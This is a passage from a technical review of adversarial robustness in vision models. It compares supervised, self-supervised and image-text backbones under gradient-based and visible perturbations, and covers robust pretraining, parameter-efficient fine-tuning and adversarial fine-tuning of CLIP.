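PGD at ε = 1 reduces all eight models to 1.5% accuracy or less, so all eight would score close to zero under AutoAttack's rule. MoCo v3 averages 40.5% because the average combines attacks like this one with others that barely work.

C&W and a related image-specific attack reduce every model's accuracy to less than 0.2%. These attacks nearly always find a perturbation that fools the model, so the length of the perturbations would have been more informative than the accuracy.

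The average also depends on how often each attack appears. PGD at ε = 0.25 is counted twice, with 20 steps and with 40, and the results are almost identical. Together, the two versions account for about 30% of MoCo v3's lead over the supervised model under image-specific attacks. Among the 16 universal attacks, two account for about 45% of MoCo v3's lead. One of them, SSP, distorts the network's internal features without using labels. Under SSP, MoCo v3 has 48.6% accuracy and the supervised model has 9.4%.

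Under PGD, the same four self-supervised methods beat the supervised model at both ℓ∞ limits and under ℓ2, while SimCLR, DINO and SwAV do worse, so the ranking isn't a result of averaging. The type of pretraining affects how far an image lies from the decision boundary, but the distance is small for all the models.

### Differences among self-supervised methods

MoCo v3 is the most robust of the eight models and SimCLR is near the bottom, although both use the same contrastive loss. This weakens an earlier claim that contrastive learning is fragile because it spreads features evenly over a sphere. To find out what makes MoCo v3 different, Çağatan and colleagues attacked its predecessors, MoCo v1 and v2. Version 1 compares each image with a queue of earlier ones. Version 2 adds a small nonlinear network, called a projection head, between the backbone and the loss, and distorts the training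 images more heavily. Version 3 drops the queue, adds a second small network called a prediction head, and uses larger batches.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 71% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 24.6% | 41.2% | 52% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.9% | 30.7% | 41.4% | 48% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 46% |

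Çağatan and colleagues credit the projection head for most of the gain from version 1 to version 2, and the prediction head for much of the gain after that. Each version changed several things at once, so the experiment can't confirm either explanation. The 100-epoch checkpoint allows a fairer comparison between versions 2 and 3, because their clean accuracies are close. In that comparison, version 3 is about six points better under image-specific attacks and no better under universal ones.

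They also suggest that momentum, the slow updating of a second copy of the network, contributes to robustness, because MoCo v3 and BYOL both use it. But MoCo v1 also uses momentum and has the largest drop of any model here. DINO updates its teacher network the same way and does no better than the supervised model.

Data augmentation seems to improve robustness. A version of BYOL trained only with cropping and colour changes lost 54% of its accuracy under attack, while a version trained with full augmentation and a batch size of 128 lost 49%. Their clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.2% and 69.7%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 left the relative drop almost unchanged.

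Longer pretraining raised accuracy both with and without an attack. Under attack, MoCo v3 lost 48% of its accuracy when pretrained for 100 epochs and 46% when pretrained for 1,000, and SwAV lost 60% after 100 epochs and 57% after 800. At least for these two methods, longer pretraining doesn't appear to improve accuracy at the expense of robustness.

### DINO and MoCo v3 with vision transformers

Only DINO and MoCo v3 had publicly available vision transformers (ViTs) as well as ResNets. The smaller ViTs in the table are about the size of ResNet-50, and ViT-B has roughly four times as many parameters.

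| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.25 | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 55% |
| DINO, small ViT | 77.0% | 51.0% | 37.8% | 46.1% | 46% |
| DINO, ViT-B | 78.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% | 48.2% | 42% |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 42.4% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 46% |
| MoCo v3, small ViT | 73.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% | 26.3% | 61% |
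| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 76.7% | 45.1% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 51% |

Moving from a ResNet to a similar-sized ViT doubles DINO's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.25 but lowers MoCo v3's by nine percentage points. Among supervised models, plain ViTs had seemed to do better than ResNets under attacks at very small ε. Whether they do better among self-supervised models seems to depend on the pretraining method.

The averages for universal attacks are not comparable between architectures. The ASV attack leaves every ViT at 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, but leaves the two ResNets at about 68%. Three versions of another attack, FFF, barely affect the ViTs but cut the ResNets to between 16% and 59%. Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt FFF for transformers because its designers built it around ReLU activations. Without these four attacks, the small DINO ViT averages 42.2%, only slightly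 more than its ResNet's 40.4%, while the small MoCo v3 ViT averages 16.9%, far below its ResNet's 44.7%. The universal attacks therefore give firmer evidence that MoCo v3 is less robust with a ViT than that DINO is more robust with one.

Some of the other ViT figures look unreliable. At ε = 1, the small DINO ViT has 1.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM, 0.0% under 20-step PGD and 3.8% under 40-step PGD, although a 40-step attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack.

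### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

Most people who download a backbone use it for something other than classifying ImageNet. Çağatan and colleagues transferred the eight ResNets to nine other datasets, including aircraft, cars, flowers, textures and CIFAR-10. With linear probing, the models ranked mostly as they had on ImageNet. MoCo v3 averaged 80.5% accuracy without an attack and 40.3% with one, compared with 74.6% and 31.2% for the supervised model. The rank correlation between a model's relative drop on ImageNet and its drop on the new datasets was 0.93.

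The results again differed between datasets in ways the average doesn't show. Under PGD at ε = 0.25, MoCo v3 had 11.0% accuracy on aircraft, compared with 1.6% for the supervised model. On CIFAR-10, the supervised model had the highest accuracy of all eight models, at 36.9%.

With full fine-tuning, the average drop from image-specific attacks shrank from 60% to 49%, and its rank correlation with the drop on ImageNet fell to 0.12. For universal attacks, the average drop shrank from 49% to 43%, and the correlation stayed high, at 0.88. MoCo v3 still had the smallest drops, but the gap between supervised and self-supervised models narrowed considerably. The difference between the two correlations is informative, but neither value is precise because only eight models were tested.

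The effect is clearest in the results for FGSM at ε = 0.25:

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, linear probing | CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, linear probing | CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.8% | 62.3% | 24.5% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR | 37.9% | 67.3% | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 33.0% | 72.0% | 19.3% | 62.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 33.0% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| VICReg | 33.0% | 68.6% | 22.3% | 43.4% |
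| BYOL | 31.0% | 67.0% | 19.0% | 61.2% |
| DINO | 27.6% | 77.8% | 16.0% | 52.9% |
| SwAV | 19.4% | 79.9% | 11.1% | 54.6% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning nearly reverses the models' ranking by robustness to image-specific attacks. The supervised model falls from first to last, and SwAV rises from last to first. On CIFAR-100, the supervised model ends up third. Tests on frozen backbones therefore give little indication of which model will best resist these attacks after fine-tuning.

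FGSM is a weak attack, as the BiT results on CIFAR-10 showed, so part of the improvement may not be real. With linear probing on CIFAR-10, all seven self-supervised models scored higher under FGSM at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.25, so the one-step search must have overshot at the larger limit.

Çağatan and colleagues looked for the source of the vulnerability by comparing the backbone's features f with the class scores l, before and after the FGSM attack. Their direction ratio is

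D = mean(1 − cos(l, l_adv)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f_adv))

A value above 1 means that the attack turns the class scores further than it turns the features. A second ratio, M, makes the same comparison for the length of the change. Regressions on the two ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between linearly probed models, but only 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. The researchers take this as a sign that the classification layer amplifies the perturbation until fine-tuning stabilises it. The evidence is weak because each dataset contributes only eight models. With eight points, two predictors unrelated to accuracy loss would explain about 29% of the variation on average.

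### Segmentation and object detection

A segmentation model labels every pixel and is usually scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Çağatan and colleagues attached a segmentation network to each of the eight frozen backbones. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the attacks cut the scores from 74–78% to 17–20%, and the supervised model did slightly worse than the others. But on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the supervised model had the smallest relative drop, 74%.

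The advantage of self-supervised pretraining disappears in segmentation and is inconsistent in detection. With frozen backbones, the supervised model lost 79% of its score at detecting people in photographs, in the middle of the models' 75% to 85% range. But when the backbones were trained along with the detector, it was the least robust, losing 89%. It was also the least robust on the larger COCO dataset, where it lost 67% and Barlow Twins lost 50%. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the layers added for each task matter more than the backbone.

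### Large visible changes

A different kind of test gives self-supervised models a much better reputation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 released models under changes that anybody can see, with no limit on their size and no use of the model's gradients. There are six categories:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- translucent circles laid over the image;
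- translucent grids of polygons laid over it;
- objects cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background;
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage;
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

The attack success rate is the share of images that the model classifies correctly before the change but gets wrong after it. ImageNet-R pictures have no unaltered originals, so the study estimates their rate from the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary photographs of the same classes. The overall rate is the mean of the six category averages, and lower is better. The study's third group, which it calls "contrastive", contains only image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP. The last two columns below are averages of the study's figures for individual models.

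| Pretraining | Models | Overall | ImageNet-R | Other five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | 34.3% | 44.7% | 32.2% |
| Self-supervised | 11 | 28.4% | 35.4% | 27.4% |
| Image-text | 16 | 27.9% | 11.5% | 31.2% |

Nearly all of the image-text models' advantage over supervised ones comes from ImageNet-R. On the other five categories, they are only one point better. The web collections they were trained on probably contain plenty of drawings and paintings like those in ImageNet-R, which may explain the advantage there.

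The self-supervised models range from 10.3% for DINOv2-G, the best of the 36 models, to about 66% for MAE, the worst. The original DINO, a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1k, has a rate of about 46%, close to the 48% of a supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same images. The self-supervised group also includes two BEiTv2 models fine-tuned with ImageNet labels, and PaliGemma, which answers questions about images. Rates vary so much within each group that the difference between 34.3% and 28.4% is weak evidence that learning without labels improves robustness. The study concludes that the type of pretraining has a limited effect.

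### Separating data volume from model size

The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Fitted to data volume alone, the attack success rate falls by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in images. Fitted to model size alone, it falls by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. These slopes can't be added, because larger models usually train on more data (the correlation is 0.59 in this sample), so each slope includes some of the other variable's effect.

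A joint fit separates them, with D for the number of images and N for the number of parameters:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀ D − 12.53 · log₁₀ N

In the joint fit, the slope for model size hardly changes, but the slope for data falls from 3.2 to about 0.5. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the attack success rate by 13.5 points under the data-only fit, but by only two points under the joint fit with model size held constant.

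The joint fit probably understates the value of data. Two CLIP models with the same architecture were trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images, both sets selected by the MetaCLIP method. Their overall rates were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. The fit also leaves out architecture, objective, image resolution and data quality, and the study gives no error bars.

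DINOv2 shows how much these omissions matter. Its four sizes have rates of about 33%, 22%, 13% and 10%, 9 to 15 points lower than the joint fit predicts. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* attributes this to DINOv2's training set, a curated collection of 142 million images. That may be right, but DINOv2 also has its own training objective, and its smaller versions learned from the largest one, so the study can't isolate the effect of curation.

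Curating training data can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. A CLIP model trained on two billion images chosen by a quality filter resisted colour changes better than the two MetaCLIP models of the same size. But it was the worst of the three against the most opaque circles, with an attack success rate of 87.7%, compared with 77.3% for the model trained on the larger MetaCLIP collection. The study suggests that the filter had removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

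Fine-tuning a model on similarly altered images can improve its accuracy as much as switching to a better backbone. With the hardest polygon grid laid over images from ten easy classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26.2% correctly and DINOv2-B classified 86.5%. The ResNet-50 reached 87.2% after three epochs of fine-tuning in which half the images had a fainter, simpler grid. Six human volunteers averaged 93.3%. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 did much worse when the grid had colours it had not been trained on.

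### Small worst-case perturbations of foundation models

The masks, colour shifts and corruptions are either random or the same for every model, not optimised to do the most damage to a particular network. These results therefore don't show how DINOv2 or CLIP would perform under PGD. As in the linear example at the start, a model can tolerate heavy random damage and still fail under a tiny optimised change. The study leaves gradient-based attacks to future work.

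In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) trained classification and segmentation layers on top of the frozen small version of DINOv2. Both systems performed well when images were flipped, blurred or JPEG-compressed, but failed under gradient-based attacks.

Their main contribution is an attack that needs only the backbone. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that many applications share, and an attacker may not know what layers an application has added. An ordinary attack uses the loss of one task, so its perturbation often fails on others. Pulfer and colleagues instead push the backbone's output away from its original direction:

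1. They average the backbone's features over a set of training images and subtract this mean from every feature vector. Some backbones produce vectors that all point roughly the same way, which would otherwise make any two images look similar.
2. They compute the cosine similarity between the features of the original image and those of the perturbed one.
3. They run 50 steps of PGD to make this similarity as low as possible, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.
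4. They round the result to whole pixel values, save it as an image file and load it again before testing.

The last step makes these perturbations more realistic than the ones at ε = 0.25, which rounding would erase. They are also larger, and in the comparisons they typically change a pixel value by about 2.5 out of 255.

The paper tests a task-agnostic attack on 18 vision transformers with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, including DINO, DINOv2, MAE and four other self-supervised families. The tasks are classification, segmentation, image retrieval, captioning and answering questions about images. The attack's score on each task is the performance lost under it divided by the performance lost under an attack designed for that task, so 100% means that knowing the task gives the attacker no benefit. The paper reports that an attack aimed at one task does the most damage to that task,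 but that the task-agnostic attack works across tasks, model sizes and datasets.

This comparison can't show whether class labels would have helped, because every model in it learned without them. However, Pulfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which DINO was no harder to attack than a supervised model in classification, which matches the tie between the two ResNet-50s. With this attack, one perturbed file can disrupt several applications that share a backbone with public weights, even if their owners keep the added layers secret.

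## Adversarial pretraining and what fine-tuning keeps of it

A backbone pretrained only on unperturbed images, with or without labels, has almost no robust accuracy at the usual attack limits. Robust pretraining includes adversarial examples at this stage. One well-funded group could then do the expensive training once, and others could fine-tune the model for tasks where they have few images. This only works if the model stays robust after fine-tuning, which changes the weights that made it robust.

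### Robust pretraining with labels

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested adversarial pretraining with a WRN-28-10. They trained the network adversarially on labeled ImageNet-1k images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with five epochs of adversarial training. The comparison network started from random weights and trained adversarially on CIFAR alone for 100 epochs. The attack was 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

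| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random weights | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 and 9.2 points but left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so measuring only clean accuracy would have missed the gain.

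The baseline was weak, though. The network trained from random weights overfit severely, classifying 100% of its attacked training images correctly but only 45.8% of the attacked test images. Gowal and colleagues later trained a baseline with the same architecture that scored five points higher, and adding photographs improved that baseline by more than seven points. The two papers used different attacks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from training on more images.

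Hendrycks and colleagues report that the gain in robustness came only from pretraining against an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. Pretraining on the extra images without an attack gave no substantial robustness, and neither did pretraining against a targeted attack, which pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class.

The robust features carried over even when the researchers froze the backbone and trained only the last layer adversarially. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than after 100 epochs of training from random weights. The researchers also repeated the pretraining with a smaller network, leaving out the 153 ImageNet classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points, so the pretraining data doesn't need to include the classes of the new task.

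### Clean accuracy of robust backbones on new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pretrained four ResNets of different sizes on ImageNet, with and without ℓ2 adversarial training, and transferred them to 12 datasets by linear probing and by full fine-tuning. On each dataset, they compared the clean accuracy of the best robust model with that of the best standard one. They did not measure robust accuracy after transfer, so their results don't show whether robustness transfers, although people often cite the paper as evidence that it does. The last column below is the mean of their 12 figures.

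| Transfer method | Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | Pets | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Robust | 95.5% | 81.2% | 44.2% | 92.1% | 73.6% |
| Linear probing | Standard | 81.3% | 60.1% | 38.5% | 91.9% | 68.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | Robust | 98.7% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | Standard | 97.7% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 94.4% | 86.6% |

Robust backbones transfer well despite being much less accurate on ImageNet. When Salman and colleagues trained one architecture adversarially with an ℓ2 limit of 3, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.7% to 56.8%, but its CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer rose from 96.1% to 97.3%.

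The advantage under linear probing is about five points on average, and the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of it. The ℓ2 limit ε that worked best in pretraining was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. A model trained at a limit of 0.1 or 0.3 has little protection at the usual limit of 2, so on most tasks the backbone that transfers best is only slightly robust.

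Salman and colleagues suspected that resolution was the cause. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 turns each pixel into 49, so any difference between two classes covers many pixels and has a large ℓ2 length. A backbone that ignores small changes can still detect it. In a sharp photograph, two aircraft models may differ only in a few small details, and adversarial training trains the network to ignore details that small. When they shrank all the datasets to 32×32 and enlarged them again, the effect of ε on accuracy looked almost the same on every dataset as on CIFAR. Most experiments on robust pretraining use CIFAR, so they may make it look more useful than it would be on sharper images.

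### Adversarial examples without labels

PGD perturbs an image to increase a loss, and that loss doesn't have to involve class labels. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) used three self-supervised tasks, whose correct answers come from the image. In Rotation, the network predicts which multiple of 90 degrees the image was rotated by. In Jigsaw, it predicts how the pieces were shuffled, and in Selfie, which patch belongs in a masked spot. The attacker perturbs the image to make the network's answer wrong, and the network trains on the perturbed image.

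They combined no pretraining, standard pretraining and adversarial pretraining with several ways of fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Each range in the table covers the three tasks, and robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All weights, adversarial | 84.7% | 47.2% | 99 |
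| Standard | All weights, adversarial | 85.2–86.7% | 50.4–51.0% | 45–60 |
| Adversarial | All weights, adversarial | 84.5–86.0% | 49.6–51.1% | 46–50 |
| Adversarial | Later layers only, adversarial | 72.8–82.3% | 32.6–45.1% | 47–64 |
| Adversarial | Later layers only, ordinary | 78.9–86.8% | 2.7–18.2% | 82–99 |
| Adversarial | All weights, ordinary | 93.1–94.8% | 0.0% | 86–93 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights removed the robustness entirely. Adversarial fine-tuning accounted for most of the final robust accuracy, and Chen and colleagues concluded that robust pretraining mainly speeds up this fine-tuning. But the speedup may not depend on the pretraining being robust, because standard pretraining shortened fine-tuning by about as much. Average robust accuracy was also slightly higher after standard pretraining (50.8%) than after robust pretraining (50.4%). The paper's headline gain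 of 3.8 points is for its best adversarially pretrained model over a model with no pretraining.

This gain is much smaller than the one Hendrycks and colleagues found, probably because pretraining and fine-tuning used the same CIFAR-10 images. The network also didn't have to adapt to a new task. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the pretraining set from 30,000 to 150,000 images, robust accuracy rose by about one point.

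Robust pretraining had clearer benefits in two other tests. In the first, the pretrained model was 0.7 points worse under PGD than a model trained on rotation prediction and classification at the same time, but 1.0 to 6.5 points better against each of 12 types of unseen attack. In the second, averaging the predictions of three models, one for each self-supervised task, raised robust accuracy to 54.6%, because the models tend to fail on different perturbations.

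### Contrastive attacks and the problem of augmentation

Contrastive learning soon replaced puzzles like Rotation and Jigsaw, and adversarial pretraining followed. The contrastive loss for one image is

L = −log [ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

Here z and z′ are the network's vectors for two altered copies, or views, of the same image, and the sum runs over the second views of all the images in the batch. The function s is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close vectors from distant ones. An adversarial example needs no more than this loss:

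1. Make two views of every image in the batch with random crops and colour changes.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels of one view, or of both.
3. Take PGD steps that increase the loss, keeping the perturbation within ε. This moves the view's vector away from its partner's and towards those of other images.
4. Update the network to lower the loss on the perturbed views.

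An ordinary attack moves an image across the boundary between two classes. This attack makes the network mistake one image for another, possibly one of the same class. The network therefore learns to resist some changes that would never have affected the label, and may remain vulnerable to some that would.

RoCL and ACL, both from 2020, introduced adversarial contrastive pretraining. RoCL treats the perturbed image as another view of the original that should match the other views. ACL can combine clean and perturbed views, with separate normalisation statistics for each because their features have different distributions. AdvCL (2021) adds a view containing only the image's fine detail and uses clusters of similar images in place of class labels, which brings the objective closer to classification.

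All of these methods need strong augmentation for contrastive learning, but it can limit the robustness they gain from adversarial training. Without heavy crops and colour changes, the network can match two views by an easy clue such as their average colour. However, adversarial training makes the network robust around the images it trains on, and heavily distorted crops are far from the intact photographs it will classify later, so this robustness may not carry over. Weak augmentation would remove the mismatch but make the matching task too easy to teach useful features.

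DynACL (2023) addresses the conflict by starting with strong augmentation and gradually weakening it, so that the network learns general features early and finishes training on nearly intact images. DeACL (2022) handles the two aims in separate stages. It first pretrains a network with ordinary self-supervision, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's vectors even when an attacker perturbs the second network's input. The fixed vectors serve as labels, so the adversarial stage does not also have to solve the matching task.

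### Why updating few weights fails from a standard backbone

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, returned to pretraining with labels and varied how many weights fine-tuning could change. Many engineers now avoid full fine-tuning because it means storing a complete copy of a large model for every task. Parameter-efficient methods freeze most or all of the backbone. Linear probing is the simplest, and the others train some small part as well as the classification layer:

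- adapters are small networks inserted after each block;
- LoRA adds a correction to some attention weights, built from two thin matrices;
- bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds;
- visual prompt tuning gives every layer a few extra learned vectors to attend to, alongside the image patches.

The robust starting models were adversarially pretrained on ImageNet-1k with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. All the fine-tuning below was also adversarial, with a limit of 8/255. The figures are robust accuracy for Swin-B under ten-step PGD at that same 8/255 limit. Caltech-256 contains images of everyday objects in about 256 classes.

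| Weights updated | CIFAR-10, standard start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech-256, standard start | Caltech-256, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.8% | 59.1% | 34.8% | 49.1% |
| Adapters | 32.8% | 55.7% | 10.3% | 52.7% |
| LoRA | 47.7% | 56.9% | 0.3% | 50.3% |
| Biases | 35.0% | 56.9% | 1.4% | 52.4% |
| Visual prompts | 35.1% | 57.4% | 18.4% | 53.1% |
| Classification layer only | 1.6% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 54.5% |

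When training started from a standard backbone, every parameter-efficient method did worse than full fine-tuning, and linear probing failed almost completely. The reason is easiest to see in linear probing, where training can change the weights w of a class score but not the backbone f that computes the features. A perturbation δ to an image x changes that score by w·(f(x + δ) − f(x)). With a standard backbone, a tiny δ changes the features a lot, often enough to make them look like another class's, and then no choice of w can keep the score stable without losing the information that separates the classes. Adapters and LoRA can change f a little, and full fine-tuning can change it much more.

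Some of the lowest figures come from training runs that failed. On Caltech-256, the Swin adapted with LoRA had a clean accuracy of 0.3%, no better than random guessing, and the bias-tuned Swin had 1.4%. These runs are weak evidence of how much robustness LoRA or bias tuning could add if training worked.

More pretraining data didn't make up for the lack of adversarial examples. Hua and colleagues also fully fine-tuned a ViT-B from a CLIP model that had seen about two billion captioned images. It reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech-256, while a standard ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone reached 50.5% and 25.9%.

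### Why linear probing can beat full fine-tuning

With a robust backbone, linear probing was the best method on Caltech-256 and the worst on CIFAR-10. To find out where linear probing's robustness came from, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the robust Swin on only unperturbed images, so any remaining robustness had to come from pretraining. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 47.1% with linear probing, 11.5% with visual prompts and 0.2% with full fine-tuning, while clean accuracy was between 85% and 88%. Adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by seven points for linear probing and 49 points for full fine-tuning.

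Full fine-tuning therefore discards the robustness it starts with and has to relearn it from the new dataset, which has only about 15,000 training images. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so it keeps what the backbone learned from a million ImageNet images, but it can't adapt those features to the new dataset. On CIFAR-10, ordinary linear probing reached a clean accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 98.7% for full fine-tuning, which means the frozen features fit these small images less well. On Caltech-256, the gap was only three points.

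Hua and colleagues propose using this gap as a forecast. If ordinary linear probing nearly matches ordinary full fine-tuning in clean accuracy, adversarial linear probing should achieve good robust accuracy. Across five datasets, the two comparisons had a correlation of 0.896. The evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because the researchers paired every linear-probing run on a dataset with every full fine-tuning run, so each run appears in many of the data points. The forecast is still useful, because ordinary training takes little enough compute to run before choosing a method.

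Similarity to the pretraining data also explains linear probing's most impressive result. On Stanford Dogs, which contains ImageNet photographs of 120 breeds, linear probing reached 45.5% under PGD, while full fine-tuning reached 24.8%. The backbone had already learned to tell these breeds apart from ImageNet and may have trained on some of the test images. On CUB-200, a separately collected set of 200 bird species, linear probing reached 24.6%, below the 31.6% for full fine-tuning.

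### Robust linear initialisation

Full fine-tuning normally begins with a random classification layer. Its early errors are large and have little to do with the quality of the features, but training passes them back through the whole backbone and changes the features anyway. Hua and colleagues avoid this with a method they call Robust Linear Initialization, or RoLI:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train the new classification layer adversarially.
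2. Keep that layer as the starting point instead of a random one. If the method adds adapters or LoRA, set their output to zero so that they change nothing at first.
3. Unfreeze whichever weights the method updates and continue adversarial training, usually with a lower learning rate.

They tested the method with AutoAttack, using an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others:

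| Method, from a robust Swin-B | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 26.6% | 18.4% | 65.7% | 40.4% | 73.5% | 44.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, random layer | 54.9% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 49.7% | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, RoLI | 56.3% | 32.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% | 73.5% | 57.0% |

RoLI improves full fine-tuning on every dataset and raises the mean by 8.7 points, but without Stanford Dogs the mean gain is only about three points. On Stanford Dogs, the RoLI model has the same robust and clean accuracy as the linear probe it started from. Updating the other weights improved neither, so the gain there comes from keeping the backbone as it was. Caltech-256 gives better evidence for the method, because RoLI beats both linear probing and ordinary full fine-tuning there by several points.

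The starting layer can help even if it isn't robust. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning scored 49.1% under PGD when it started from a random layer, 52.9% from a layer trained on unperturbed images, and 55.4% with RoLI. More than half of the gain therefore came from training the layer before changing the backbone. Training the layer on unperturbed images also takes much less time than training a robust one.

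### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP can classify images zero-shot, without a new classification layer. An engineer writes a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" for each class, and the model picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. One round of adversarial fine-tuning could therefore protect many tasks at once, but the model has to become robust without losing what it learned from hundreds of millions of captions.

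Mao and colleagues introduced the standard method, TeCoA, in 2023. It perturbs ImageNet photographs so that CLIP matches them to a sentence naming the wrong class, then trains the image network so that CLIP matches them to the right one. The text network stays frozen. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses neither labels nor text. It searches for the perturbation that moves an image's vector furthest from the clean image's vector, then trains the image network to bring the two vectors back together.

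In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training CLIP to classify ImageNet images pulls it too far from its original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, instead continues the original training on perturbed images. It uses one million captioned pictures from the web and CLIP's own contrastive loss, which is the formula given above with a caption in place of the second view. Because each image's loss depends on the other images in the batch, AdvFLYP optimises the perturbations jointly across the batch. A fuller version adds two penalties, one on the image vectors and one on the probabilities computed from them. Both keep the results for perturbed images close to those for clean images and to those of the original CLIP.

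The table shows the mean accuracy of a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with each method at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 and tested on 14 datasets without any training on them. The last three columns show accuracy under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty for moving away from the original CLIP's probabilities.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% | – | – |
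| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% | – | – |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

At 1/255, AdvFLYP has higher clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA. FARE keeps the most clean accuracy but is much less robust. At the usual 4/255, even the best of these models correctly classifies only about one attacked image in 25. CLIP's robust accuracy of 37.7% at 1/255 therefore isn't comparable to 40% or 50% for a model trained and tested at 4/255. The tasks also differ, because these CLIP models had no training images from the 14 datasets, but the drop from left to right in the table is due to ε alone.

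Xing and colleagues also re-ran TGA-ZSR, a method that steers the image network's attention towards the object named in the class sentence. It scored 37.9% under ten-step PGD, higher than TeCoA, but 0.07% under AutoAttack. The PGD result alone would have made it look like one of the best defences in the study.

AdvFLYP changes both the loss and the data, and the data seem to matter more. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss on ImageNet, with class sentences as captions, gave 31.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, a point less than TeCoA. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each ImageNet picture, contrastive fine-tuning did better than existing methods, but not as well as it did with the web pictures. Robust accuracy also kept rising with more web pictures.

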